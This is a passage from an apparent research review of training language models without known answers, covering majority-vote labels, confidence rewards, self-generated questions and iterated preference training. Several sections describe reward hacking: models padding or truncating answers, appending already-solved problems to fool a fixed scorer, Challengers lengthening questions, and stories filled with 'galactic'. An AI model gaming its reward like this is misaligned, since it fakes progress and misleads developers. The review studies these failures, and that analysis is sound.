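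The theory was much worse at predicting which networks would collapse. Ding measured each network's couplings and confidence before self-training and used them to simulate the outcome. The predictions ranked the runs well by risk, but the average predicted chance of collapse was 46%, while 71% of runs collapsed. The theory correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse for 71% of the combinations of network and dataset size, but always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%. The theory predicted that one network would be almost perfectly stable, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Changes in the couplings during training caused part of the error, but in the ordinary networks these changes were too small to explain the wrong predictions.

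Ding also tried adding a bonus for keeping "yes" and "no" balanced across each batch. In the simplified model, the bonus prevents collapse and leaves accuracy intact. In the Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed to a single answer without the bonus and none of 24 did with a strong enough one, but accuracy still fell to around chance. The network ended up giving confident, evenly balanced answers according to an arbitrary rule. Ding attributes this to the network having several directions that move many answers together, so that damping the first one let the next take over.

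This is a clear example of Goodhart's law moving to a new proxy. The bonus penalised one visible symptom, and training converged on a failure without that symptom. The bonus contained no information about which answers were right, so it could not favour the correct rule over any other balanced one.

Ding's account fits the dataset-size results of He and colleagues and is compatible with their idea of local overfitting. But Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so it is still unknown whether the account predicts the threshold in one.

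### Easier problems and pooled votes

As one remedy, Shafayat and colleagues tried training on only the easiest third of the problems. Under Ding's model, this should help because there are fewer problems and because the language model starts out more confident on them, which raises the critical number. In the table above, going from a 62% share to a 73% share raises it about ninefold. Ding suggested a similar curriculum, starting with problems the model is already confident on or small groups of them, but did not test it.

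Selecting easy problems also makes the vote more accurate, provided the selected problems really are easy. Without known answers, the obvious way to judge difficulty is by the size of the majority, but then a problem will look easy if the model gives the same wrong answer most of the time. The approach also leaves out hard problems, where a substitute for known answers would be most useful.

Other remedies change how much each vote counts. Wang and colleagues use more cautious updates on problems with split votes, and their method matched or beat the best comparable method in 24 of 30 settings. It targets only chance variation in the vote, because they accept that they generally can't detect a wrong majority without outside information. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and also trains the model away from answers the method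 judges to be wrong.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, focus on confident mistakes. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts give the same wrong answer, 30% give the right one, and 10% give a third answer. Majority voting rewards the 60% and not the 30%, so 90% of the attempts get the wrong reward. A softer rule that sets each attempt's reward to its answer's share of the attempts (0.6, 0.3 or 0.1) reduces the average error from 0.9 to 0.58. They also deliberately added errors to correct rewards on arithmetic problems. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones.

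Their method trains several models and pools their votes. If one model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, while two others give the right one 50% of the time and the wrong one 30%, the pooled shares are 43% for the right answer and 40% for the wrong one. The first model gets a correct label that its own majority vote would not have produced. Each model trains on different problems to keep the group diverse, and the reward moves from the softer rule towards the strict vote as the group becomes more confident. At the end, the researchers merge the models into one. They report results 6.2% better than the best single-model method and 3.6% below training with known answers.

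The gain from pooling depends on the models making different mistakes. If all three prefer the same wrong answer, pooling only makes the label look more trustworthy, and models with similar training data are likely to share some mistakes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check by an outside tool to the vote. The check can overturn a popular wrong answer because a program's output doesn't depend on how many attempts agree with it, but it only helps with the parts of a problem that a program can check.

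## The model's own confidence as a reward

Majority voting only works when a program can tell whether two answers are the same. That is easy for a number at the end of a mathematics problem, but two correct programs may have almost no lines in common. Confidence is easier to measure because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token as it writes, so a training program can compute a confidence score for any text from a single attempt.

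Rewarding confidence relies on the assumption that models tend to be more confident when they are right. If the most confident of several attempts is usually the best one, the reward favours good attempts without requiring a known answer. Like majority voting, it also reinforces confident mistakes.

He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with a confidence score as the reward. On 22 of them, the model became surer of its preferred answer, but whether that answer was right or wrong didn't change. The preferred answer went from wrong to right on two of the other problems and from right to wrong on one. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the attempt with the highest reward was usually correct.

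### Turning confidence into a number

Suppose an answer has T tokens and the vocabulary has V. At position t, the model gives probability pₜ(v) to each token v in the vocabulary, and yₜ is the token it actually writes. Four common rewards are:

- **Sequence probability:** p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_T(y_T), the probability of the whole answer.
- **Average log-probability:** (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ). He and colleagues call this trajectory-level entropy.
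- **Negative token entropy:** −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ), where H(pₜ) = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v). Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.
- **Self-certainty:** (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ), where U gives every token the same probability, 1/V. This equals −log V − (1/(TV)) Σₜ Σᵥ log pₜ(v).

For example, suppose a model with a three-token vocabulary writes a three-token answer, always choosing its most probable token.

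| Position | Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.93 |

The sequence probability is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43, and the average log-probability is −0.28. Averaging the last two columns gives an entropy reward of −0.64 and a self-certainty of 0.56.

Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it mostly measures how close to zero the model puts the probability of each token it didn't write. If the probabilities at position 1 changed to 0.80, 0.199 and 0.001, the chosen token would be no more likely than before. Entropy would fall only from 0.64 to 0.51, but self-certainty would rise from 0.51 to 1.82.

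### Intuitor

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used self-certainty as the only reward, a method they call Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, drawing 7 attempts per problem. Training lasted 58 steps, about one pass through the problems. For comparison, they trained the same models with known answers, and the larger one also with a majority-vote reward. The table gives accuracy for the larger model.

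| Reward | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics | Writing code | Predicting a program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Known answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding known answers on mathematics and much better on code, which none of these runs had trained on. But the gain in writing code depended on the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Accuracy was 8.1% with no penalty and 9.0% with a very small one, both slightly below the starting model's. The advantage over known answers also shrank or vanished in larger models. At 7 billion parameters, accuracy on writing code was 19.0% with self-certainty and 20.0% with known answers.

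Part of the improvement was in the form of the answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on grade-school mathematics, and it is unlikely to have learned that much arithmetic in 58 training steps. Zhao and colleagues report that before training it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and that training mostly stopped this. The choice of reward still mattered. When they rewarded the 3-billion-parameter model at random, its performance fell badly.

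The method also needs a starting model that is already capable enough. A Llama base model with near-zero accuracy didn't improve, probably because it couldn't follow the chat format.

### Ranking answers by confidence or raising it directly

Intuitor does not use the size of the confidence score itself. Like most current training with known answers, it compares the attempts at each problem and gives attempt i the weight

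Aᵢ = (uᵢ − mean of u) / (standard deviation of u),

where uᵢ is the attempt's self-certainty. Three attempts with scores of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 get weights of −1, 0 and 1. If the model becomes more confident about everything and the scores rise to 6.0, 6.2 and 6.4, the weights stay the same. Raising confidence across the board therefore earns nothing.

A more direct method is to adjust the network's parameters to maximise self-certainty. Training can then sharpen every probability distribution, whatever the model is writing. Zhao and colleagues tried this too. Accuracy rose at first, which suggests that self-certainty carries useful information, but then the model collapsed. Training with relative weights stayed stable in the same comparison.

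Relative weighting divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences between scores. Self-certainty scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 get weights of −1, 0 and 1, just as scores of 1, 2 and 3 would. When rewards come from known answers, a problem that the model always solves stops affecting training because every attempt gets the same score. But self-certainty scores are almost never exactly equal, so training keeps pushing the model towards its more confident attempts even when the differences no longer mean anything.

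### A fixed scorer and a moving one

The model's own weights determine this reward, so every training step changes both the policy and the reward. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this helps or hurts by comparing a run in which the starting model scored all the answers throughout training with one in which the current model scored its own.

The policy learned to exploit the fixed scorer at around step 100. After answering the question, it added a second problem it had already solved and its solution. This extra text was very predictable to the scorer, which raised the average. Answers suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The run that used the current model as the scorer stayed stable.

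Fixing the reward had the opposite effect in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, where a stored list of majority answers prevented collapse. Each stored answer applies to one problem, so the policy gets no reward for solving a different one. The other experiment fixed a scorer instead, which can score any text, so the policy can search for whatever text scores high.

It is less clear why the moving scorer sometimes prevented the trick, since a solved problem should also be easy for the current model to predict. It failed to prevent it when Zhao and colleagues first applied their method to a 7-billion-parameter model. That model already tended to finish a problem and go straight on to an unrelated one, and training made this worse until the model's behaviour collapsed. They got stable training by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and drawing more attempts per problem. Their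 standard prompt for the 3-billion-parameter model also included an instruction to stop as soon as it had given its answer. So their result is evidence that a moving scorer can delay or avoid one exploit, but the prompt and the training settings mattered as well.

### How each formula fails

He and colleagues compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the DAPO problems and tuning the settings for each reward separately. Over one pass through the data, they saw three kinds of failure:

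- With self-certainty or majority voting, performance declined slowly, without a collapse.
- With sequence probability, answers became too short.
- With token entropy or average log-probability, answers filled up with repeated text.

The three-token answer from earlier helps explain these results. The table shows how simple edits to it change each reward, assuming the other tokens' probabilities stay the same. In the last row, the model adds ten tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, as it might when repeating itself.

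| Answer | Sequence probability | Average log-probability | Negative token entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 | −0.28 | −0.64 | 0.56 |
| Without the last token | 0.48 | −0.37 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| Without the uncertain middle token | 0.72 | −0.16 | −0.52 | 0.72 |
| With ten near-certain tokens added | 0.39 | −0.07 | −0.20 | 2.00 |

Sequence probability is a product of token probabilities, each at most 1, so it rises whenever the model cuts a token, even one it assigned high probability. The other three rewards are averages, so the model can raise them by adding very predictable tokens. Repeating a phrase is an easy way to do this, since a phrase that has already appeared several times is likely to appear again.

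Zhao and colleagues saw the same failures. Rewarding the log of the sequence probability quickly shortened answers, and dividing it by the length made them too long. Rewarding low entropy made the 1.5-billion-parameter model write the same character whatever the prompt. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the entropy and self-certainty rewards led to similar peak accuracy over two passes through the data. Accuracy then declined steadily with the entropy reward but held with the self-certainty reward.

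The padded answer also shows a gap in the theory that these rewards sharpen a model's existing preferences. In their proof sketch, He and colleagues assume that, for most of the confidence rewards, a more probable answer always earns a higher reward. This is true of sequence probability but not of average log-probability. The padded answer is less probable than the original (0.39 against 0.43) but has a higher average log-probability, so rewarding that average can train the model toward answers that were originally less probable. He and colleagues leave self-certainty out of the sketch because a high-probability answer and a very unlikely one can both score well on it.

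The arithmetic doesn't explain why self-certainty lasted longer, since padding raises it more than it raises any of the other averages. He and colleagues suggest that self-certainty sharpens the model less aggressively, and their tuning runs are consistent with this. Changing the number of attempts or the number of updates per batch had little effect on self-certainty. It never collapsed within one pass, but it barely improved performance either. Some of its stability may come from putting less pressure on the policy.

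### What tuning changed

He and colleagues varied four settings for each of the five rewards. Their results for majority voting show how much the timing of a collapse can move:

| Setting | Effect under majority voting |
|---|---|
| 32 attempts per problem | collapse within 180 steps |
| 16 attempts per problem | collapse within 220 steps |
| 8 attempts or fewer | stable for the whole pass, about 270 steps |
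| Many small updates from each batch of answers | collapse within 20 steps |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | collapse about 40 steps later |

With more attempts, training converges faster on whichever answers win the vote. Small updates do harm because the model changes before the algorithm uses the later rewards, which are based on an older version of it.

The confidence rewards mostly behaved alike. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, postponed the collapse for sequence probability and both kinds of entropy reward. But under self-certainty, it kept the model exploring without converging and reduced accuracy.

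Nearly every setting eventually led to decline. He and colleagues then combined all the choices that had made training more stable and trained for longer, but the run still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They do not name the reward used in that run, though the experiments around it used majority voting. The result is strong evidence that careful tuning delays collapse without preventing it, but it doesn't show when training on self-certainty would have collapsed under the same conditions.

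### Confidence rewards for programming

Code looks like a natural use for these rewards, because good test cases take a lot of work to write and voting on programs is hard. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on Intuitor, tried four such rewards on 6,753 programming problems. The rewards were self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability, and the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. The researchers used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, and trained another copy on real test cases for comparison.

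At first, the confidence rewards kept up with training on test cases. On a separate coding benchmark, the model trained with token entropy peaked at 16.6% at step 30, while the one trained with test cases reached 15.4% at step 100. Scores for all four confidence rewards then levelled off or declined. Self-certainty, the most stable of them in the mathematics experiments, fell furthest, to 9.3% by step 200, which is only about two passes through the problems.

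The answers also changed differently, shrinking under all four rewards from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, compared with about 5,300 for the model trained on test cases. Repetition increased too, but the main change was that the model stopped reasoning at length. This may be because removing an uncertain token raises every one of these averages, as the table of edits shows, and long reasoning probably contains many such tokens. A model that starts with short answers can raise its reward more by padding them, while one that starts with thousands of tokens of reasoning can raise it by leaving the reasoning out. The formula limits which exploits raise the reward, but the starting model seems to determine which one training finds.

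Jin and colleagues also checked whether confidence still tracked correctness after training. By step 105, the model trained on self-certainty had become more confident about both right and wrong programs, and its confidence distinguished them less well than that of the model trained on test cases. In mathematics, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues had found that training on self-certainty gave the best separation. Zhao and colleagues' main run was much shorter, with about 52,000 answers, while Jin and colleagues had drawn over 100,000 by step 105. The models and subjects also differed, so the length of training may not fully explain the different results.

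Two changes slowed the decline. When Jin and colleagues trained directly on the benchmark's 279 problems, answers kept their length until around step 70. Allowing longer answers improved early results, but most of that advantage was gone by step 136. With self-certainty as the reward, the score still fell from 16% to 10% on the training problems, although with token entropy it held fairly steady at 14%. The changes delayed the decline for most of the rewards, but the runs were too short to show that collapse was prevented for any of them.

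### Confidence first, outside checks later

If the early gains are real and the later decline is hard to avoid, one option is to use confidence as the reward only at the start of training. Jin and colleagues took copies of the model from several points in its self-certainty training and trained each for 40 more steps on real test cases.

| Steps on self-certainty first | Accuracy after switching to test cases |
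|---|---|
| None (test cases throughout) | 15.4% |
| 50 | 15.1% |
| 80 | 12.5% |
| 105 | 12.0% |

Switching at step 50 did almost no harm and reduced the need for test cases early on, but it didn't produce a better model. After a later switch, the model didn't recover within the 40 steps. By then, its attempts at a problem had become so similar that the test cases had few differences to reward. Starting from token entropy did less lasting damage, with 15.1% after a switch at step 50 and 14.8% after one at step 105.

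Zhao and colleagues got a more encouraging result in mathematics. One pass with self-certainty followed by one with known answers reached 67.2% on competition problems, against 64.4% for two passes with known answers. Weighting both rewards equally in a single pass gave 63.2%, slightly less than the 63.6% from known answers alone. These differences are small and come from single comparisons on one model. In both studies, someone also has to decide when to switch, and they can't use the confidence score to do so because it keeps rising after accuracy has begun to fall.

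## Models that write their own training problems

Rewarding a model's confidence or its majority answers removes the need for known answers, but someone still has to supply the problems. Several recent systems have a language model write those too. Typically, one copy of the model writes questions, another answers them, and the writer's reward depends on how the other copy does. Flaws in the measure of a good question matter more here than in a curriculum that selects from a fixed list, because the writer can learn to produce any question within its ability that earns a high reward.

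### The R-Zero loop

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one base model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions and the Solver answers them. They train in turns:

1. The Challenger writes a batch of questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times.
2. Each question earns the Challenger 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, where p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. A question that resembles others in the batch earns less.
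3. After five training steps of this kind, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps a question if between three and seven of the Solver's ten answers match the most common one.
4. The Solver trains on the kept questions for 15 steps, with its own majority answers as pseudo-labels, and the next round begins.

A question earns 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven do, and 0 if all ten do.

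Huang and colleagues justify this reward by citing a theoretical result that the distance between the Solver and an optimal policy is at least proportional to p(1 − p), the same expression as learnability. But in that result, p is the Solver's success rate, which requires known answers. R-Zero has none, so it uses agreement with the majority instead, which equals the success rate only if the majority answer is right.

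### An even split has several causes

Suppose the Challenger asks a hard problem, and the Solver gets it right in five of ten attempts and makes a different mistake in each of the other five. The designers want this kind of question, and it earns the full reward of 1.

Now suppose it asks, "How many whole numbers are there between 10 and 20?" Half the Solver's answers are 9 and half are 11, depending on whether it counts the endpoints. This question also earns 1, but the Solver can't learn any mathematics from it. A third way to earn 1 is to string together easy steps. If the Solver gets each step right 97% of the time, it gets a chain of 23 steps right about half the time.

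The filter in the third step of the loop would keep all of these questions. Huang and colleagues argue that it also acts as quality control, because very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or badly posed. That works when answers scatter widely, but a question with exactly two readings falls in the middle of the accepted range.

An ambiguous question, unlike a task decided by a coin flip, earns the Challenger reward only for a while. Training on the pseudo-label teaches the Solver to stick to one reading, and the Challenger then has to find another ambiguity.

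### Rising scores and worsening labels

The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. In the middle column, the Solver trained on questions from an untrained Challenger.

| Base model | No training | Untrained Challenger | Trained Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.6% | 45.0% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 48.6% | 52.1% | 53.7% |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 26.6% | 27.5% | 29.3% |
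| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 36.4% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

All four models improved, and training the Challenger helped in every case. (The abstract gives the smaller Qwen model's gain as 6.49 points, slightly less than the table implies.) But for the larger Qwen model, about two thirds of the gain came from practising on an untrained Challenger's questions, so the adaptive reward accounts for only the remaining third. Two hand-made constraints also mattered. In tests on the smaller Qwen model, removing the penalty for similar questions lowered mathematics scores by about 3 points, and removing the filter lowered general reasoning scores by more than 4.

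Meanwhile, the Solver's pseudo-labels were getting worse. Huang and colleagues estimated their accuracy by comparing them with answers from stronger models, GPT-4o in one analysis and Gemini in another. These are the results for the smaller Qwen model:

| Round | Mathematics average | Labels correct according to GPT-4o | Labels correct according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 79% | 71% |
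| 2 | 48.4% | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5% | – | 42% |

The two judges' results differ in level but move in the same direction. Huang acknowledged to VentureBeat that this is a fundamental problem for self-evolving training.

Bad labels don't fully explain why performance eventually fell. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when Gemini still judged 71% of its labels correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% of its labels were judged correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also reduces the model's diversity and amplifies its biases. Training with majority voting can collapse even on problems written by people, so the Challenger may not be responsible for all of the decline.

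Sharing one set of weights between the two roles made things worse. The combined model peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model setting problems for itself becomes overconfident.

### Harder questions or worse questions?

Majority answers became even less reliable in *AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a later system with more rounds. A single model writes tasks, answers them and criticises the answers. In each round it writes 1,000 tasks and answers each one 16 times. In its task-writing role, the model is trained to produce tasks on which its answers disagree moderately, as measured by their entropy.

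AERO labels a task by testing the model's two most common answers rather than by taking the majority answer. It tells the model that the first is wrong and asks it to solve the task again, then does the same with the second. If both new attempts reach the same answer, that answer becomes the label. If they differ, AERO doesn't train its answering or criticising roles on the task. This filters out tasks where the model simply switches to the other common answer each time it is told one is wrong. The new attempts can match only if the model repeats an answer it was told is wrong or reaches the same third answer both times.

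Gao, Ma and colleagues compared these labels, and the ones a majority vote would have given, with answers from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1:

| Round | Majority vote | AERO's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 72% |
| 2 | 62% | 75% |
| 3 | 45% | 65% |
| 4 | 43% | 61% |
| 5 | 35% | 51% |

AERO's labels stayed more accurate, though part of their lead may come from leaving out tasks on which the corrections disagreed. They also seem to have been more useful for training. The model's average across nine benchmarks rose from 45.7% to 48.5% in its best round, compared with 46.9% for majority-vote labels.

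Over the same five rounds, the share of tasks with the desired level of disagreement rose from 47.5% to 70.9%. So the question-writer got much better at what it was trained to do, while the majority answers to its questions got much less reliable. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, but so would harder tasks, to which Gao, Ma and colleagues attribute the decline in accuracy.

Label accuracy alone can't show whether the vote is missing more correct answers or more of the questions are defective. Suppose a share w of the questions have exactly one correct answer, the vote finds it for a share a of those, and every other question gets a wrong label. Label accuracy is then w × a. If all the questions were sound at first, a fall from 70% to 35% could mean that a has halved, or that a is unchanged and half the questions are now defective.

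Huang and colleagues offer some evidence that R-Zero's questions got harder. They gave the Solver from the first round 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, and its accuracy fell from 59% to 53% to 47%. But that Solver had trained on questions from the first-round Challenger, so familiarity may have made the first set easier. The base model, which hadn't trained on any of the Challenger's questions, scored 48%, 52.5% and 44%. With 200 questions per set, differences of that size could be due to chance. GPT-4o's answers were also used as the answer key, so an ambiguous question would look hard whenever GPT-4o's answer was based on a different reading from the tested model's.

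EasyRL, the method in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is close to a control because it never writes questions. The experiment started with 2,000 easy mathematics problems with known answers and 18,000 harder ones without, all from a published collection with difficulty ratings. The model first trained on the easy problems. It then labelled the hard problems on which its confidence was fairly high, trained on them, and returned to the rest in later rounds.

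For a 7-billion-parameter model, label accuracy on the whole hard set rose from 41% to 46% over three rounds, but only 29% of the labels on newly accepted problems were correct in the second round and 14% in the third. No question-writer was involved, so label accuracy can fall sharply just because the easier problems get used up. This makes Gao, Ma and colleagues' explanation plausible, although EasyRL's late problems were also unusual, because they were left over after the model had been unsure about them in earlier rounds.

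The best evidence for exploitation comes from *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025), which shares several authors with R-Zero. When Yu, Liang and colleagues reran R-Zero, a measure of the variety of word pairs in its questions fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It recovered only as the questions became extremely long, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs anyway. The questions also became harder for the base model to answer. The researchers interpret this as reward hacking, in which the Challenger made questions difficult by making them long.

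Making a question longer is a simple way to get wrong answers, as the chain of 23 easy steps illustrates. Some long questions do require deeper reasoning, but word counts alone don't distinguish them from padded ones. Comparing questions of equal length from different rounds would help.

The most direct test would be to have mathematicians read a random sample of questions from every round and mark the ones with exactly one correct answer. That would measure w separately from a. A cheaper test would be to have several strong models answer the same questions. Their answers should mostly agree on a hard but sound question, even where the Solver fails, but split on an ambiguous one, as the Solver's do. In R-Zero, the gap between the two judges' estimates of label accuracy grew from 8 points to 14 over three rounds. This fits with the questions getting worse, but it could also mean that one judge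 had more trouble with harder questions.

Neither test shows whether a question is worth training on. To find out, one could train fresh copies of the base model on questions from different rounds, using carefully checked answers, and compare the copies on a separate benchmark. If the later questions improved the model as much as the earlier ones, the main problem would be the labels. If they improved it less, the problem would be the Challenger's reward.

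### Loops with an outside anchor

Other systems use information the model did not produce in the training loop. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes and solves coding tasks, and running the code determines the correct answer. In SPICE (2025), the Challenger writes questions from documents in a large collection and takes the answers from the text. R-Few, by Yu, Liang and colleagues, gives the Challenger up to five human-written questions as examples each time it writes a new one. The Solver trains on both the human questions and the new ones.

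Yu, Liang and colleagues compared these methods on nine benchmarks, five in mathematics and four in general reasoning. They ran R-Zero themselves but copied the results for *Absolute Zero* and SPICE from the SPICE paper.

| Method | Outside anchor | Average, 4-billion model | Average, 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| R-Zero | none | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| *Absolute Zero* | code execution | 46.9% | 52.8% |
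| SPICE | documents | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| R-Few | about 2,300 human examples | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few | about 11,600 human examples | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 human examples | 54.3% | 56.0% |

General-Reasoner is an ordinary training run on the full set of examples that R-Few samples from. On the larger model, R-Few did slightly better with a twentieth of the data.

The gains over the base model are probably somewhat overstated. On grade-school mathematics, the smaller base model scores 72.6% in this comparison but 87.8% in the R-Zero paper. That benchmark accounts for nearly a third of R-Zero's total gain here, and much of the gain on it probably reflects how the base model was tested. Differences between the trained methods are less affected.

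*Absolute Zero* scored below R-Zero, even though its answers were reliable and R-Zero often trained on wrong ones. One likely reason is that *Absolute Zero* trained on coding tasks, while R-Zero trained on mathematics, and five of the nine benchmarks are mathematical. Another possible reason is that correct answers don't make problems useful. *Absolute Zero*'s proposer receives a reward of 1 − p for a problem, where p is the solver's success rate, and nothing if the solver never succeeds, so the reward is highest for problems that the solver almost always gets wrong.

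Suppose the proposer writes a program that reverses the digits of a number, multiplies the result by 7, takes the remainder after dividing by 101, and repeats these steps 40 times. A solver that can't run the program will rarely get the output right, so the problem earns nearly the full reward, but it teaches little except careful arithmetic. The executor can reliably check the answer but not whether the problem was worth solving.

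SPICE's documents are a weaker guarantee of correctness, since a document can contain errors and the Challenger can misread it, but they give the loop a steady supply of subject matter from outside the model. The Challenger's reward still peaks when half the answers are right, and a question about an obscure detail can achieve that as well as one about an important idea.

R-Few's anchor is a set of human examples that show the Challenger what sensible questions look like, which is almost the reverse of an executor checking answers. R-Few's questions kept a stable length and variety, while R-Zero's did not. But nobody checks the answers to the new questions, and the Solver still trains on its own majority votes for them. Any protection against wrong labels has to come indirectly, from clearer questions and from the human questions mixed into training.

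EasyRL uses only human-written problems, so ambiguity is much less of a concern, and it starts with 2,000 correct answers. With these, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.5% for ordinary training with all 20,000 answers. This result is less secure than it looks, because nearly all of the four-point rise in the average in the third round came from six more correct answers on two contests with 70 problems in total.

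*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the proposer–solver loop to models that use a search tool. It uses no curated questions or answers, and its reported results match or exceed those of strong supervised methods.

### When checking is easier than solving

He and colleagues tested another kind of anchor on the number puzzle Countdown, in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, one way to make 58 from 3, 7, 8 and 25 is (25 − 8) × 3 + 7. There are 7,680 ways to order four numbers, choose the operations and place the brackets, but checking a proposed solution takes only three calculations.

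Their method, self-verification, uses this difference. He et al. classify its reward as external because it depends on checking being easier than solving, not on the model's confidence or on agreement between its answers. They report that performance kept improving without collapsing.

The method's name and verification prompts indicate that the model, rather than a scoring program, checked the solutions. If so, the check was not grounded, although a program could easily provide a grounded check for Countdown. Training could then reinforce solutions that exploit the model's checking mistakes. For example, if the model never noticed when a solution broke the rules by using the same number twice, but sometimes rejected correct solutions, the rule-breaking solutions would receive more reward on average.

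The result is still encouraging for tasks where the model's checking is much more reliable than its solving. Countdown is an especially favourable case because its rules are simple and the arithmetic is easy. A model checking its own long mathematical proof may miss a mistake it made while writing the proof.

### Plateaus and disagreement between solvers

The newer methods delay the decline seen in R-Zero, but so far their gains also stop after a few rounds. EasyRL's smaller model averaged 37.1%, 38.6%, 40.3%, 40.4% and 39.5% in rounds one to five. AERO's gains levelled off or fluctuated by the fifth round, especially for a 3-billion-parameter model. Gao, Ma and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of small models, a shortage of tasks at the right difficulty, and worsening labels.

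They also found that the timing of the updates matters. When all three roles trained on data from the same round, mathematics performance eventually fell below the starting model's. They attribute this to the question-writer learning to suit a model that had since been updated, which made its new questions too easy. Training the answering and criticising roles on the previous round's data instead kept performance rising over the five rounds. This helps the question-writer match its questions to the current model, but it gives no new information about which answers are right.

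Another response is to change what the Challenger is rewarded for. CPMobius, a 2026 system that He et al. mention, rewards the question-writer for changes in the solver's performance, a form of learning progress. This could avoid rewarding questions that never teach the solver anything. But if performance were judged by the solver's own majority answers, learning to stick to one reading of an ambiguous question would count as progress.

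Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, reward the Challenger when three solvers disagree. The solvers are two copies of a trained Qwen model, one of which samples more randomly, and a smaller Llama model. Each solver answers a question ten times and submits its most common answer. The disagreement score is the entropy of these three answers, scaled from 0 to 1. It is 0 if all three agree, about 0.58 if one differs, and 1 if all three differ. The Challenger earns half of this score on top of a reward for uncertainty across all 30 answers.

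The new reward raised average accuracy on three sets of competition problems from 44.4% to 45.7%, while accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 90.0% to 89.4%. The baseline was R-Zero after one round, and the new method gave the Challenger another round of training. A second round with R-Zero's ordinary reward would have been a fairer comparison, because it would show how much of the small gain came from the extra training. Selvendran and Zhang ran only one round with the new reward and say they have not tested whether it prevents collapse over several rounds.

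Using different models can reveal a question that one solver answers confidently only because of its biases, but it doesn't show whether the question is a good one. Suppose both Qwen solvers always answer 9 to the question about whole numbers between 10 and 20, and the Llama solver always answers 11. R-Zero's reward, computed from either Qwen solver alone, would be zero because that solver always gives the same answer. Under the new reward, the same ambiguous question gets about 0.62 out of 1, and the majority vote then labels 9 as the correct answer.

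## Reward models retrained on the policy's latest outputs

Human preferences give training outside information, but developers usually stop collecting them after training the reward model on people's comparisons of the starting model's answers. As the policy changes, it writes answers unlike any that people judged, and the reward model's scores for them become less reliable.

In *iterated* training from human feedback, which is widespread in industry, developers repeat the whole process:

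1. The current policy writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. People choose the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model learns from these comparisons, and possibly from earlier ones too.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model, and its answers supply the next round of comparisons.

Retraining should help because answers that one reward model overrated become training data for the next. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write stories using a fixed reward model. By the end, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In another round of comparisons, readers could rank such stories lower.

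Retraining only works if the two answers in a pair differ in the relevant way, because the reward model learns from the difference between them. If 98% of stories contain "galactic", both stories in a pair will contain it about 96% of the time, and those comparisons carry no information about whether readers like the word. Developers can avoid this by collecting comparisons before a flaw spreads, or by taking one answer in each pair from the starting model.

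### Four rounds with a gold reward model

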